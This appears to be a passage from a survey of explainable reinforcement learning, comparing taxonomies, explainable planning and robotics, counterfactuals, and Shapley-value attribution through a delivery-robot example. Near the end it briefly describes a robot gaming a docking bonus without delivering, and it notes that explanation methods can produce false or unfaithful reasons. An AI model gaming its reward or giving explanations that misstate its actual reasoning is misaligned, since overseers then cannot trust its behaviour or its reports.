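Qing and colleagues object that the categories of Milani and colleagues overlap. They argue that policies written as programs, which appear under feature importance, also explain long-term goals and so belong at the policy level. Some methods that summarise behaviour also identify important training points, a task that belongs in the learning process and MDP category.

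Milani and colleagues had already partly answered the second point. They reserve "training points" for single transitions that influenced what the agent learned, and "policy level" for trajectories that show how it behaves over time. The distinction is clear enough in principle, though one method could do both. The first point is stronger, since a short program can contain loops and conditions that describe a strategy as well as a reaction to one state.

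Milani and colleagues also place some papers in two categories, which Qing and colleagues do not mention. Milani and colleagues list a study by Zahavy and colleagues both at the policy level and among the saliency maps. The study maps how a network groups the states of Atari games. Under the category "learning process and MDP", they discuss a method for generating situations in which an agent expects to do badly, and they list the same paper among the saliency maps.

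Qing and colleagues claim that their scheme "avoids ambiguity" by assigning each method to one category according to its primary objective, but they place several methods in two categories. The linear model U-tree, a decision tree with a small linear formula at each leaf, appears in both their table of agent-model methods and their table of state methods. They list SDRL, a system that combines planning with reinforcement learning, in the table of reward methods and then describe it as an example of task decomposition. They list two more papers as reward methods and later cite both as task methods.

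HIGHLIGHTS would also be difficult for them to classify. They do not classify it themselves, but they say in a remark about another paper that strategy summaries correspond to agent-model explanations. This would place HIGHLIGHTS beside VIPER, as Saulières does. However, they put a very similar method, which searches an agent's history for interesting moments, among the state methods.

Saulières also lists some papers twice, often for good reason. SHAP explains an action when applied to one state, and shows which features matter to the policy in general when applied to every state in one or more episodes. Several papers do both, and another explains both actions and the policy by combining reward decomposition with a hierarchical policy. This overlap is harmless when the categories describe what a method can do. It causes trouble only when a survey is meant to give each method one correct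 place, because choosing a "primary" objective is then a matter of judgement.

### What the numbers of papers show

Rachum and colleagues pooled three surveys, by Vouros, by Milani and colleagues (the 2024 journal version), and by Saulières (a 2025 preprint). They sorted the methods into five groups by explanation target and counted the papers in each.

| Target | A question about the robot | Papers |
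|---|---|---|
| Policy | How does it make decisions in general? | 192 |
| Action | Why did it charge this morning? | 105 |
| Learning | How did training lead it to charge first? | 17 |
| Trajectory | Which moments made this run late? | 11 |
| Objective | What is it trying to achieve? | 3 |

On the whole, researchers have probably concentrated on policies and actions and neglected everything else, but the individual numbers depend heavily on how people classified the papers.

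The order of the top two categories depends on where a classification puts readable policies, such as decision trees and programs. Saulières counts 88 papers on them as explanations of a policy, and Rachum and colleagues classify them the same way. Milani and colleagues treat such methods as explanations of individual actions. Moving the 88 papers would change the totals to roughly 104 for policies and 193 for actions, reversing researchers' apparent preference for explaining policies.

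The policy figure may also be too high for other reasons. Saulières notes that about 30 of the works listed under policy mainly had other aims, such as better performance, and that they were included because they happen to make something readable. Rachum and colleagues say they exclude methods whose main purpose is to summarise a policy, yet their policy row includes whole categories that contain such methods. It is unclear whether HIGHLIGHTS and similar methods are among the 192.

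The smaller numbers are no easier to interpret. Rachum and colleagues match "learning" to the learning process and MDP category, but in the 2022 version of that survey, only two of the 13 papers in the category trace behaviour to training experiences. The others mostly concern rewards or models of the environment. The figure for objectives is 3, although more than three papers use rewards in their explanations. Rachum and colleagues give reward decomposition as an example of explaining an action, which is correct if papers are classified by what they explain, but this removes most reward-based work from the objective row.

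Pooling the three surveys adds less evidence than it appears to, because they are not independent samples. Saulières collected papers partly from twelve earlier surveys, including the other two. Rachum and colleagues caution that some papers leave their target implicit and that people can disagree about the main question a method answers. And a count of papers measures what researchers have published, which may have little to do with what the robot's customer or the manager needs to know.

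The scarcity of work on trajectories is the most reliable finding, since Saulières's journal version has a category designed for such work and still lists only 13 papers. But classification affects even this finding, because Rachum and colleagues found no matching category in the other two surveys, so a paper on trajectories had to go under another category. For example, EDGE, which explains a whole game of Pong, was filed under learning process and MDP.

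## The view that explainable reinforcement learning is a distinct branch

Dazeley and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the same features of reinforcement learning. They call explainability for an agent "clearly a subset of XAI", but say that its characteristics require "its explicit separation" from current XAI research.

They see no contradiction between calling XRL a subset of XAI and calling it a distinct branch, apparently because the first claim is about XRL's aim, which it shares with XAI, of making AI systems understandable, and the second is about how researchers organise their work. Most XAI research, in their account, shows how one input led to one output, mainly to help developers debug. They think that filing XRL under the same heading misrepresents what agents could explain, and that a separate name would help researchers track progress and find gaps. Similarly, reinforcement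 learning is part of machine learning, but most textbooks treat it as a separate branch alongside supervised and unsupervised learning.

### Time, goals and levels of explanation

Their main argument is that an agent's present state depends partly on what it did earlier, whereas a classifier treats each photograph as a separate case. Each transition therefore carries an "implied causation", and a sequence of transitions can explain how the agent reached its current state or where it is heading. The delivery robot might have a low battery at noon because it took a long route that morning, and a method that examines only the noon state would miss this.

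However, the causation is only implied. Dazeley and colleagues note that an action fully determines the next state only in a deterministic environment, and a robot's environment isn't deterministic because wheels slip and other people get in the way. A trained agent's logs are also incomplete, because if the robot always charges when its battery is low, they don't show what would have happened if it had delivered immediately. The 40% estimate for the risk of a breakdown has to come from training, when the robot still tried both actions, or from a simulator.

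They also argue that an agent's goal may need explaining. Users of a classifier know that it is meant to give the right answer. An agent maximises a reward that stands for a goal, and some agents switch between goals or balance conflicting ones. People nearby may not know which goal such an agent is pursuing, so naming it can explain what the agent is doing.

Explanations can then cover intentions and social life as well as reactions. Dazeley, Vamplew and colleagues (2021), in *Levels of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human-Aligned Conversational Explanations*, adapted a scale from research on animal behaviour. A vervet monkey might raise the alarm automatically when it sees a snake, or approach a patch of colour in the trees because it wants fruit. Their scale has four levels, shown here with invented examples for a hospital delivery robot.

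| Level | What the explanation refers to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive (zero-order) | The agent's response to what it perceives now | The battery was low |
| Disposition (first-order) | Its current goals, beliefs or memories | Avoiding a breakdown had priority over punctuality |
| Social (second-order) | Its beliefs about mental states, usually those of others | A nurse seemed about to cross the corridor |
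| Cultural (Nth-order) | What it has determined that others expect of it | People in this building pass on the left |

They add a "meta-explanation", which covers how the system produced the explanation itself.

The original delivery robot has one fixed reward and no model of other people, so it can reach only the lower levels of this scale. It would need several objectives before its priorities were worth explaining, and a model of other people's intentions before it could give a social explanation. Dazeley and colleagues accept this, calling it "relatively meaningless" to explain the choice of goal when there is only one, and saying that an agent without a model of its environment is essentially learning a habit. The argument about goals therefore applies mainly to agents with several goals or objectives, and they want researchers to use such agents more often.

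### The Causal XRL Framework

Their Causal XRL Framework connects these ideas in a diagram of causes. They adapted it from Böhm and Pfister's Causal Explanation Network, a psychological model of how people explain behaviour. The main chain is

$$\text{perception, expectation} \rightarrow \text{disposition} \rightarrow \text{goal} \rightarrow \text{action} \rightarrow \text{outcome}$$

"Expectation" means the social and cultural demands on the agent, and "disposition" is a temporary internal condition, such as having crossed a safety threshold. The seventh component is an event outside the agent's control, which can cause an outcome directly or change the agent's disposition.

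Suppose the delivery company builds a new robot that normally prioritizes speed but switches to safety when its charge falls below a threshold. On one delivery, its sensor registers a low battery (perception), so it starts prioritizing safety (disposition). To avoid a breakdown (goal), it goes to the charger (action), and the parcel arrives late (outcome). A broken lift that added ten minutes to the trip would be an event.

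A listener probably doesn't want the whole chain of explanation, so Dazeley and colleagues propose starting at the highest level and moving down only if the listener wants more. They cite Anderson's study of 124 non-experts, in which explaining both an agent's perception and its behaviour improved people's understanding but imposed a disproportionately high mental load.

The chain describes this robot accurately because its software contains a threshold and a switch between objectives. A neural network trained on a single reward could behave the same way without any part that corresponds to a disposition or a goal. If a system used the chain to explain that network's behavior, the customer would get a fluent explanation that does not accurately reflect how the network makes decisions.

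For agents with one preset goal, Dazeley and colleagues offer a simplified framework with only perception, action and outcome, which they say covers most existing XRL. They accept that ordinary XAI methods can explain much of the perception part, because agents usually interpret their surroundings with the same kinds of network as classifiers. They note that two states can look alike but require different actions or occur far apart in time, which complicates the explanation. But they see the real difference between XRL and ordinary XAI in how actions lead to outcomes.

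They classify everything in the simplified framework as zero-order, which fits badly with their argument about time. For example, a comparison of the outcomes of charging and of delivering immediately gets the same level as a heat map of a photograph. The paper on levels instead treats explanations based on causal models and predicted outcomes as early work on goal-directed explanation. The scale measures intention, so it cannot show how far into the past or future an explanation reaches.

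Some methods do look ahead in this way. Saulières describes one by Cruz, Dazeley and Vamplew that gives an action's probability of success. Their original version relied on a memory of past transitions, and a later one approximates the probability from action values. This is easy for the delivery robot. If $p$ is the chance that immediate delivery succeeds, then

$$10p - 20(1-p) = -2$$

so $p = 0.6$. The calculation works because there are only two outcomes and both rewards are known.

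*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) argues that action values don't show when outcomes will happen. Its method breaks down an action's expected outcomes by time step. If delivery takes one step after charging, the value of 7 for charging becomes −1, −1, −1 and +10, which shows the customer that delivery is certain after a short delay.

### Delayed rewards and dependent data

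Krajna, Brcic and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in reinforcement learning*, credit Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz with being the first to emphasise XRL as a distinct branch. They add three technical reasons why explanation research has concentrated on supervised learning:

- Rewards can arrive long after the actions that earned them.
- It is then hard to tell which actions deserve the credit, which researchers call the credit assignment problem.
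- An agent's actions affect which states it sees next, so its data are not independent samples from one fixed distribution.

These are primarily problems for training, but some of them also complicate explanation. Someone who considers XRL ordinary XAI could object that the finished policy is a fixed function, however hard it was to learn. Even so, explaining to a customer why a parcel was late requires identifying which of the morning's decisions mattered, which is a credit assignment problem. Dependent data also cause trouble for explanation methods that need a sample of typical inputs, because which inputs are typical depends on the policy. A robot that charged earlier in the day, for example, would encounter different states.

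Krajna and colleagues distinguish reactive explanations, which concern the immediate moment, from proactive ones, which concern longer-term consequences. If a self-driving car stops, a reactive explanation is that a pedestrian appeared in front of it, and a proactive one is that the car would otherwise have hit the pedestrian. Krajna and colleagues classify 13 of the 28 papers in their table as proactive.

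They also recognise that an experienced listener can work out the proactive explanation from the reactive one. A customer who knows that robots with flat batteries get stranded may need to hear only that the battery was low. Few people could do the same for a move in Go whose benefit appears much later.

Their boundary is questionable in places. For example, they call reward decomposition reactive, although the delivery robot's −8 for breakdowns is a forecast. They also keep the local/global and intrinsic/post-hoc distinctions and add four of their own, so one can treat XRL as distinct and still use XAI's vocabulary.

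### Counterfactual explanations for agents

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to change for a system to produce a different output. For example, someone refused a loan might learn that a higher income would have led to approval. In *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) examine why such explanations were rare for agents. They accept that tools such as LIME and SHAP can explain a single action, but argue that the usual definition of a counterfactual is too narrow for agents.

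They use the factors from the Causal XRL Framework to widen the definition of a counterfactual. Any of five things can be different: the state features, the goal, the preferred objective, an outside event or a social expectation. Each can lead to a different action, plan or policy, which makes fifteen types of counterfactual. In one of their examples, a passenger in a self-driving taxi is confused by a detour. The taxi is on its way to collect someone else, and would have taken the shorter route if its goal had been to deliver the current passenger.

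One counterfactual about the delivery robot's objectives changes the penalty for each charging step from 1 to $c$. Charging would then be worth $10 - 3c$, which is less than −2 when $c$ is above 4. A robot trained with such a high penalty for delay should therefore deliver at once.

Changing $c$ now would not affect the finished robot, so this counterfactual describes a different robot that someone would have to train. If a robot took its priorities as an input, an engineer could change them and observe the effect. But the priorities would then be another input feature, which ordinary counterfactual methods could handle. Someone who considers XRL ordinary XAI could accept many of the fifteen types on these terms.

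Gajcin and Dusparic have a stronger argument about whether a counterfactual can be reached. Methods for classifiers generally look for small changes to the input, assuming these are easy to make. In a chess example, one such method produced a position that looked very similar to the original but could not be legally reached from it. Because outcomes can also depend on chance, following a counterfactual's advice may not produce the promised result.

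Neither problem is unique to agents, since a loan applicant cannot become younger and a lender can change its criteria. But an agent's environment has the advantage of already containing the rules, so a program with access to it can test which states are reachable.

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) compared the two approaches on a simulated bike-sharing system, in which an agent moves bikes between five stations. They tried to explain the agent's decisions in 100 states. One method generated counterfactuals after training on a dataset of the agent's transitions, while three others searched through sequences of actions in the simulator.

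| | Dataset-based method | Search methods |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible counterfactuals | 82% | 100% |
| Time for each counterfactual | Under a millisecond | 35 to 191 seconds |
| Training beforehand | About 16 hours | None |

This is weaker evidence for special methods than it seems. "Plausible" meant meeting three constraints, one of which was that no station held more bikes than its capacity. A method designed for classifiers could enforce those constraints without considering time. The test also had no human participants, so it cannot show whether people find reachable counterfactuals more useful.

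### Which property carries the case

Time and goals usually occur together in reinforcement learning, but other systems separate them. In a one-step bandit problem, an agent chooses an action, receives a reward and starts again in a situation its choice did not affect. A program that picks a headline for each visitor to a news site is roughly like this. Its action value is only the expected immediate reward:

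$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[r \mid s,a]$$

A planner, such as Khan and colleagues' course adviser, takes actions that have later consequences, but it does not learn by trial and error.

| System | Pursues reward | Actions affect later states | Learns by trial and error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph labeller | No | No | No |
| Headline picker | Yes | No | Yes |
| Course adviser | Yes | Yes | No |
| Delivery robot | Yes | Yes | Yes |

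An engineer could replace the headline picker with a supervised model that predicts clicks and chooses the headline with the highest prediction. Explaining either system would be much the same task, so learning from reward does little to justify a separate branch. Most of the justification comes from temporal dependence, because the course adviser's explanations have to describe what a choice is likely to lead to in later terms.

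The levels of explanation do not depend on learning either. The paper on levels lists A* (a search algorithm) and dynamic programming among the methods that can use some notion of belief or desire. According to the paper, disposition explanations are most developed in belief-desire-intention agents, which engineers typically program with explicit beliefs and goals.

Learning makes explanation harder because an agent's value estimates can be wrong, its behaviour depends on its training history, and it may have no model of the environment to consult. Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz consider planners inherently more transparent because they have such a model. But their three arguments do not rely on these difficulties, and they support a boundary between classifiers and sequential agents better than one around reinforcement learning.

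### How much of the framework researchers use

Qing and colleagues call the Causal XRL Framework "clear and rigorous", but object that existing methods mostly explain how perceptions and actions lead to outcomes. Only a much simpler form of the framework describes those methods.

This is a good reason not to classify current papers with the full framework, but Dazeley and colleagues had already made this point and proposed the simplified version because of it. They intended the full framework mainly to guide future research, and knew of no XRL work that explained events or expectations. A research agenda can be worthwhile before it is carried out, though this one would be more convincing with working examples of its upper levels. The four methods in the bike-sharing study, for instance, still produce alternative states without changing the agent's goals or objectives.

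There has been more progress on causes and consequences. Saulières notes that the causal model behind the StarCraft II explanations had to be built by hand. *CausalXRL* (2026) infers causal graphs from the experience of agents that have no model of their environment. On four benchmarks, its models accurately predicted the agents' behaviour. It produces a global graph for an overview and local models for counterfactual questions about particular situations. It therefore follows the argument about time but keeps XAI's labels "global" and "local".

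Other researchers want causal explanations but still use standard XAI tools. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Production Scheduling via Explainable AI*, Fischer, Hüsener and colleagues (2024) criticize XAI methods because they typically connect inputs to outputs without giving a causal interpretation. Yet they explained a factory-scheduling agent with SHAP and a gradient-based method. To test the explanations, they used knowledge of the factory and the agent's reward function to write hypotheses in ordinary language, then checked whether the feature scores agreed with them.

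## The view that the proper field is sequential decision-making as a whole

Imagine three delivery robots that all charge first when the battery is low. One learned this by trial and error. Another uses a planner, a program that searches a model of the task for the best course of action. In that model, its designers set the chance that immediate delivery succeeds at 60%. The third follows a rule a programmer wrote. A customer with a late parcel would ask the same question about any of them, and probably doesn't know or care how the company built the robot.

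People who hold the fourth view would therefore organise research around sequential decision-making, whatever method produced the behaviour. XRL would be one part of a field that also covers planners and robots. Saulières, by contrast, surveys only agents trained by reinforcement learning.

The line between learning and planning is not sharp. *A Review of Symbolic, Subsymbolic and Hybrid Methods for Sequential Decision Making* (Núñez-Molina, Mesejo and Fernández-Olivares, 2023) treats the two as rival approaches to the same kind of problem and reviews systems that combine them. Even Saulières includes three papers in which a planner picks the sequence of sub-tasks and learned policies carry them out. It would be odd to study how to explain the planner and the policies of such a system in separate fields.

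But the same question can need different answers for different robots. For the learning robot and the planning robot, the company can truthfully cite the expected returns of 7 and −2. The programmed robot never calculated a return, so the reason for its behaviour is whatever the programmer had in mind. The three robots share an explanation target, but one method may not be able to explain them all.

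### Explainable agency and goal-driven agents

In 2004, van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso published a paper on "an explainable artificial intelligence system" for the tactics of small military units, so the phrase referred to agents well before most people associated it with classifiers. In *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017) count this system among the closest precedents for the kind of agent they wanted. The system recorded its decisions during a mission and gave reasons on request, but it did not make its own plans.

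Langley and colleagues use "explainable agency" for an autonomous agent's general ability to explain its decisions and the reasoning behind them. They require four things of such an agent:

- It can explain the choices it made while planning, including the alternatives it considered and what it expected from each.
- It can report what it did, in as much or as little detail as the listener needs.
- It can explain how events diverged from the plan and how it adapted.
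- It can put all this in familiar terms, such as beliefs, goals and activities.

The agent would need a detailed memory of the options it considered, the actions it took and the surprises that made it change its plans. Langley and colleagues knew of no agent that met all four requirements.

The requirement about diverging from a plan is the furthest from what XRL surveys cover. Suppose the planning robot sets off for a charger upstairs, finds the lift broken and uses another charger. It can tell the customer what it intended, what went wrong and what it did instead. A learned policy might take the robot along the same route, but it only maps each state to an action, so it has no plan to diverge from. EDGE can explain a failure, such as a lost game of Pong, but not what the agent had meant to do.

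Langley and colleagues assume that agents plan by search, so their proposal does not show that a learned agent could meet the same standard. *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency* (Langley, 2019) later extended the idea to agents that follow social norms and use them to justify their actions. This extension resembles the cultural level of Dazeley and colleagues' scale.

*Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) separates data-driven from goal-driven XAI. Data-driven XAI explains how input data led to a model's decision. Goal-driven XAI aims to build agents and robots that justify their behaviour to lay users, who can then judge what the agent is capable of and where it will fail. One system the paper reviews, ARTUE, compares the states it predicted with those it observes. When they differ, it looks for a hidden cause and may adopt a new goal.

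They also divide agents into deliberative agents, which plan with a model of the world; reactive agents, which respond directly to what they sense; and hybrids. They classify both reward decomposition and model-free reinforcement learning, in which the agent builds no model of how its environment works, as "reactive". The label has the same weakness here as in Krajna and colleagues' scheme. The learning robot does not look ahead when it acts, but training has already built the later consequences into its action values.

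### Explainable planning

Researchers in explainable planning have a more formal account of what an explanation should achieve. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, write a planner as

$$\mathbb{A} : \Pi \times \tau \mapsto \pi$$

The planning algorithm $\mathbb{A}$ takes a problem $\Pi$, which specifies the possible states, the possible actions, and each action's effects and cost. It also takes a required property $\tau$, such as the lowest possible cost, and returns a plan or policy $\pi$. A good explanation lets a person verify that $\pi$ has the property $\tau$.

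Anyone who has $\Pi$ can check a plan without knowing which algorithm found it, and most methods in explainable planning rely on this. That is probably the best technical argument for the wider field, because the same check could work on a learned policy for the same task. The two literatures already overlap, since Chakraborti and colleagues' survey of planning includes reward decomposition, the Atari saliency maps, and Khan and colleagues' course adviser.

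Some questions that planning researchers try to answer have close counterparts in XRL. If someone asks why an action is in a plan, the system can trace what the action makes possible. For example, charging gives the robot the power it needs for the trip. If someone asks why the robot did not follow another plan, the system can find a plan that meets the person's condition, such as "no charging", and compare it with the original.

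Explainable planning also addresses why a problem has no solution, a question with no obvious counterpart in reinforcement learning. Suppose a robot must deliver a parcel to the fifth floor and the lift is broken. The planner finds no plan, but the system can offer an "excuse", a change to the problem that would make it solvable, such as a working lift. It can also show a simplified version of the problem that is still unsolvable, which makes the obstacle easier to see. A learned policy gives an action in every state, including states from which the goal is out of reach, so a learning robot might drive back and forth in front of the lift without anything in its policy indicating that the task is impossible.

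Planning researchers have also done much more work on what the user believes. In *model reconciliation*, the system compares its own model of the task with the user's and explains the difference. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) defines such an explanation as a change to the user's model that makes the system's optimal plan optimal in that model too.

Suppose the customer thinks that immediate delivery succeeds 95% of the time and that charging takes five steps. With those beliefs, the two actions are worth

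$$Q(\text{deliver}) = 0.95 \times 10 + 0.05 \times (-20) = 8.5$$

$$Q(\text{charge}) = -5 + 10 = 5$$

so the customer expects the robot to deliver at once. Correcting the charging time raises the value of charging to 7, which is still below 8.5. Correcting the success rate to 60% lowers the value of immediate delivery to −2, and charging becomes the better choice. The smallest sufficient explanation is therefore that immediate delivery succeeds only 60% of the time. The customer is still wrong about the charging time, but that makes no difference to this decision.

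Reward decomposition would show every customer the same table, whereas model reconciliation selects the fact that this particular customer doesn't know. To do this, the system must know what the customer believes, which the original method assumed it did. Chakraborti and colleagues describe later versions that allow for several possible sets of beliefs, or infer the beliefs from the alternative the person suggests. They also report that the same procedure can find false explanations if the designers drop the requirement that explanations be true.

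Their survey leaves out plans that fail in an open world and problems during execution. The case of the robot that meets a broken lift on its way to the charger therefore belongs to explainable agency more than to explainable planning, although both concern planners.

### Explainable robots

In *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, Sakai and Nagai (2021) imagine a user who asks a robot for a cold fizzy drink and sees it head for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. The user might ask what it is doing, how a drink from the pantry will be cold, and why it did not go to the refrigerator. The robot could answer that it is fetching a drink from the pantry, that it will add ice, and that the user's younger brother drank the cold one this morning.

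Someone who gives a photograph to a classifier already knows what the program is doing, so the "what" question hardly arises in ordinary XAI. It comes up often with robots because their bodies, abilities and background knowledge differ from ours. Sakai and Nagai conclude that a robot has to estimate what the user expects and explain only how its actions differ from that, since no one could absorb a full account of every action.

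They leave ordinary XAI out of their survey because they consider it mainly a debugging tool. They also criticise XRL because a transparent policy only shows which action goes with which state, so the agent can only say that an action should maximise its reward. This goes too far, since they themselves mention reward decomposition, which gives the delivery customer a better reason. The criticism is stronger for "how" questions, because a model-free agent can't predict the steps between its action and the result without an added component.

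Sakai and Nagai cover reinforcement learning agents that have an explicit model of their environment, and they regard explaining these agents' decisions as a planning problem. They therefore divide reinforcement learning according to whether the agent has such a model.

### The Dagstuhl seminar and the 2026 overview

These groups worked largely apart until recently. In September 2024, 27 researchers from reinforcement learning, planning, robotics, cognitive science and related areas met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, to look for a common framework. Baier, Keane and colleagues (2025) published the results in *Explainable AI for Sequential Decision Making*. The five organisers then wrote an overview, *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Baier, Keane and colleagues, 2026), for the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence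 (AAAI). They argue that work within separate subareas has produced useful methods but has made it harder to share ideas between them.

They define sequential decision-making as an agent making a series of related decisions over time while it pursues a goal or optimises a reward or cost. Earlier decisions, current observations and expected future states may all influence each decision. The definition does not mention learning. They then name three things that may need explaining:

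- **The sequence of decisions and what led to it.** This includes actions, states and goals, but also human input, the agent's history and influential training data.
- **The decision-making algorithm.** In reinforcement learning, this includes how the agent explores and how it credits earlier actions for later rewards.
- **The environment.** This includes the agent's model of the world, any mismatch between the model and reality, and the way designers turned the task into an MDP.

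In the late parcel example, the sequence is charging then delivering, the algorithm is Q-learning or a planner, and the environment includes the 40% risk of a breakdown. The overview also compares what researchers in each subarea do and neglect.

| Subarea | Typical work | Neglected according to the overview |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Justifying plans, comparing them with alternatives, correcting the user's model | Communicating large plans and policies |
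| Reinforcement learning | Interpreting and summarising policies | Correcting the user's misunderstandings of the task |
| Robotics | Showing intentions through movement, augmented reality | No specific gap named |

Baier and colleagues point out that even a simple plan can have hundreds or thousands of steps, so planning researchers need summaries as much as anyone. They add that neither planning nor reinforcement learning researchers have made much use of media such as augmented reality, which could also help people understand what a software agent is doing.

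The general definition is too broad to mark a clear boundary. The reinforcement learning group at the seminar sensibly required the environment to have a state that matters, which excluded standard bandit problems such as the headline picker but included bandits whose rewards drift over time. The general definition, however, would include a headline picker that is still learning, because its earlier choices influence its later ones. In the seminar report, Baier and colleagues even give a series of automated diagnoses from MRI scans as an example of sequential decision-making, and note that explaining it might involve no policy or reward function.

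The overview goes further and calls any single decision a trivial case of sequential decision-making. Taken literally, this would include the photograph labeller and make explaining classifiers a small part of explaining sequential decisions. Baier and colleagues reasonably regard single decisions as less interesting, but the field's boundary then depends on researchers' interests as well as on the definition.

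The seminar's reinforcement learning group also stayed close to ordinary XAI, writing in its list of ways to explain decisions that they "inherit everything from typical XAI". But the group revised one of XAI's distinctions, proposing that an explanation can be local in how many states it covers and in how much time it covers. An explanation of the robot's rule for low batteries covers many possible states but only one moment of choice, while an explanation of this morning's run covers a single path over a longer time.

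Some researchers already meet to discuss sequential decision-making as a whole. A call for papers from Asadi (2025) announced a second special session on the subject at the 2026 World Conference on Explainable AI and listed planning, online search and reinforcement learning together as topics. In its survey of methods, *From Features to Actions* (2026) similarly argues that, for agents built on language models, techniques for explaining single predictions need adapting to decisions in several steps.

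### Moving methods between subareas

The overview's boldest claim is that every explanation method it discusses could in principle apply in the other subareas. It also notes that researchers have done very little to bring model reconciliation into reinforcement learning. One similar attempt shows that such a transfer can work but has drawbacks.

Finkelstein, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms*, describe a taxi that drives to a fuel station when an observer expects it to go straight to its passenger. Their system changes the environment, retrains the taxi and checks whether it now does what the observer expected. Letting the taxi drive through walls does not produce the expected behaviour, but removing its need for fuel does, so the observer probably did not know it needed fuel. This method differs from model reconciliation, which changes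 the person's model, rather than the agent's environment, until the agent's behaviour makes sense in it.

They tested this in 12 environments, with up to three changes in a row. A basic search matched the expected behaviour most closely but was slow. A faster version reused earlier training and tried changes in groups. In one environment, the basic search took more than seven times as long as the faster version. In its worst single-agent environment, the faster version matched 84% of the expected behaviour.

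Most of the computation goes into learning. A planner can solve the altered problem again, but a reinforcement learning agent may need retraining for every candidate explanation, and the agents in this experiment trained for at least 600,000 episodes in each environment. In three environments, the researchers also had to estimate the transition probabilities before they could make one kind of change. The observers were programs that planned with incomplete information, so the experiment does not show whether the explanations would help a person.

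In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Nashed, Goldman and colleagues (2022) looked for one method that would work for many different agents. They represent the calculation that solves an MDP as a causal diagram and search it for the quantities that made the agent choose its action. The same algorithms can examine state features, rewards, transition probabilities or the values of later states. For the delivery robot, raising the success rate of immediate delivery to 95% would change the decision, but removing the breakdown penalty alone would not. Their full definition of a cause also considers changes to several quantities together. Participants in a user study significantly preferred these explanations to those from existing methods. A later version, *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, adds a taxonomy of explanations for MDPs.

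However, the part of the diagram that deals with rewards and transitions reproduces the calculation of a planner that knows both, and the learning robot never did that calculation. Nashed and colleagues say that approximate versions can extend to model-free agents, but an explanation could then give good reasons for charging that played no part in how the robot came to charge.

### What a wider field could lose

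A field defined without reference to learning might neglect what learning does to an agent. A badly chosen reward is a common example, but a weak one. If the designers add a bonus each time the robot docks with its charger, the robot may dock repeatedly without delivering anything. A planner with the same reward would do the same, so people who study planners have just as much reason to explain this behaviour.

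Training experience is a better example. Suppose the robot trained with old batteries, when 40% of immediate deliveries ended in a breakdown. The company has since fitted new batteries, and now only 5% do. Immediate delivery is now worth 8.5 and charging first is worth 7, but the robot still always charges first, so it never collects the data that would correct its estimate. The customer who believed in a 95% success rate was right, but model reconciliation would change that belief to match the robot's model, because it treats the agent's model as true.

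A planner with an outdated model would make the same mistake, but an engineer could find the 60% figure in the model and change it. The learning robot has only a value of −2 for immediate delivery. To explain that number, someone has to look back at the training runs and find that they all used the old batteries.

Baier and colleagues have a partial answer. Their framework explicitly includes influential training data and the learning algorithm, both of which the seminar's reinforcement learning group had proposed. The seminar report also acknowledges that each group may face its own challenges. Questions about data can also apply to planners. For example, a student using Khan and colleagues' course adviser could reasonably ask which of the records behind it made a course look risky.

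Adding training data to a framework does not create methods for explaining the data's influence, though. Such methods are already rare in XRL, as Milani and colleagues' table showed, and merging XRL with planning and robotics would make them an even smaller share of the combined field. The framework is also unfinished. Baier and colleagues call a unified taxonomy a critical next step, and researchers have not agreed on one even for reinforcement learning alone.

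## What feature attribution explains when the model is a policy

Feature attribution is a good test of whether the results of a method made for classifiers mean the same thing for an agent. SHAP can be applied to a policy as easily as to a classifier, and it assigns a number to every feature of the state, but researchers disagree about what that number means.

### The Shapley value

SHAP estimates Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game fairly among its players. Player $i$'s share is

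$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all players, and $v(C)$ is what the group $C$ achieves without the others. The bracket is what player $i$ adds by joining that group. The fraction is the proportion of all joining orders in which exactly the members of $C$ arrive before $i$, so the sum is the player's average contribution over all orders.

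Suppose two parties in a parliament hold 49 seats each and a third holds 2. No party has a majority alone, but any two have one together. If the parties join a coalition one at a time, the second to join always turns a losing group into a winning one. Each party is second in a third of the possible orders, so all three have a Shapley value of 1/3, even though one holds only 2 seats.

Shapley proved that only this division satisfies four conditions. The shares add up to the total gain. Players who always add the same amount get equal shares, and a player who never adds anything gets nothing. If two games are combined, each player's share is the sum of their shares in the two games.

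For a classifier, the features are the players, and $v(C)$ is the model's expected output when only the features in $C$ are available. Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so the missing values have to be filled in. The *marginal* approach takes them from randomly chosen examples, as if the features were independent. The *conditional* approach averages only over examples that match the available features. If a model ignores a feature that is correlated with one it uses, the marginal approach gives the ignored feature no credit, while the conditional approach may give it some.

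### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

A classifier has one obvious output to divide among its features, but an agent has several. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, argued that earlier researchers had confused them. Their extended version, *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), separates three explanation targets:

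- **Behaviour** is the probability that the policy takes a particular action.
- **Outcome** is the return the agent can actually expect.
- **Prediction** is an estimate of that return, such as the output of a value network.

They call the framework SVERL. Each target needs its own $v(C)$. For behaviour and prediction, SVERL uses

$$\tilde{\pi}_s^a(C) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\,\pi(s',a) \qquad\qquad \hat{v}_s(C) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\,\hat{v}^\pi(s')$$

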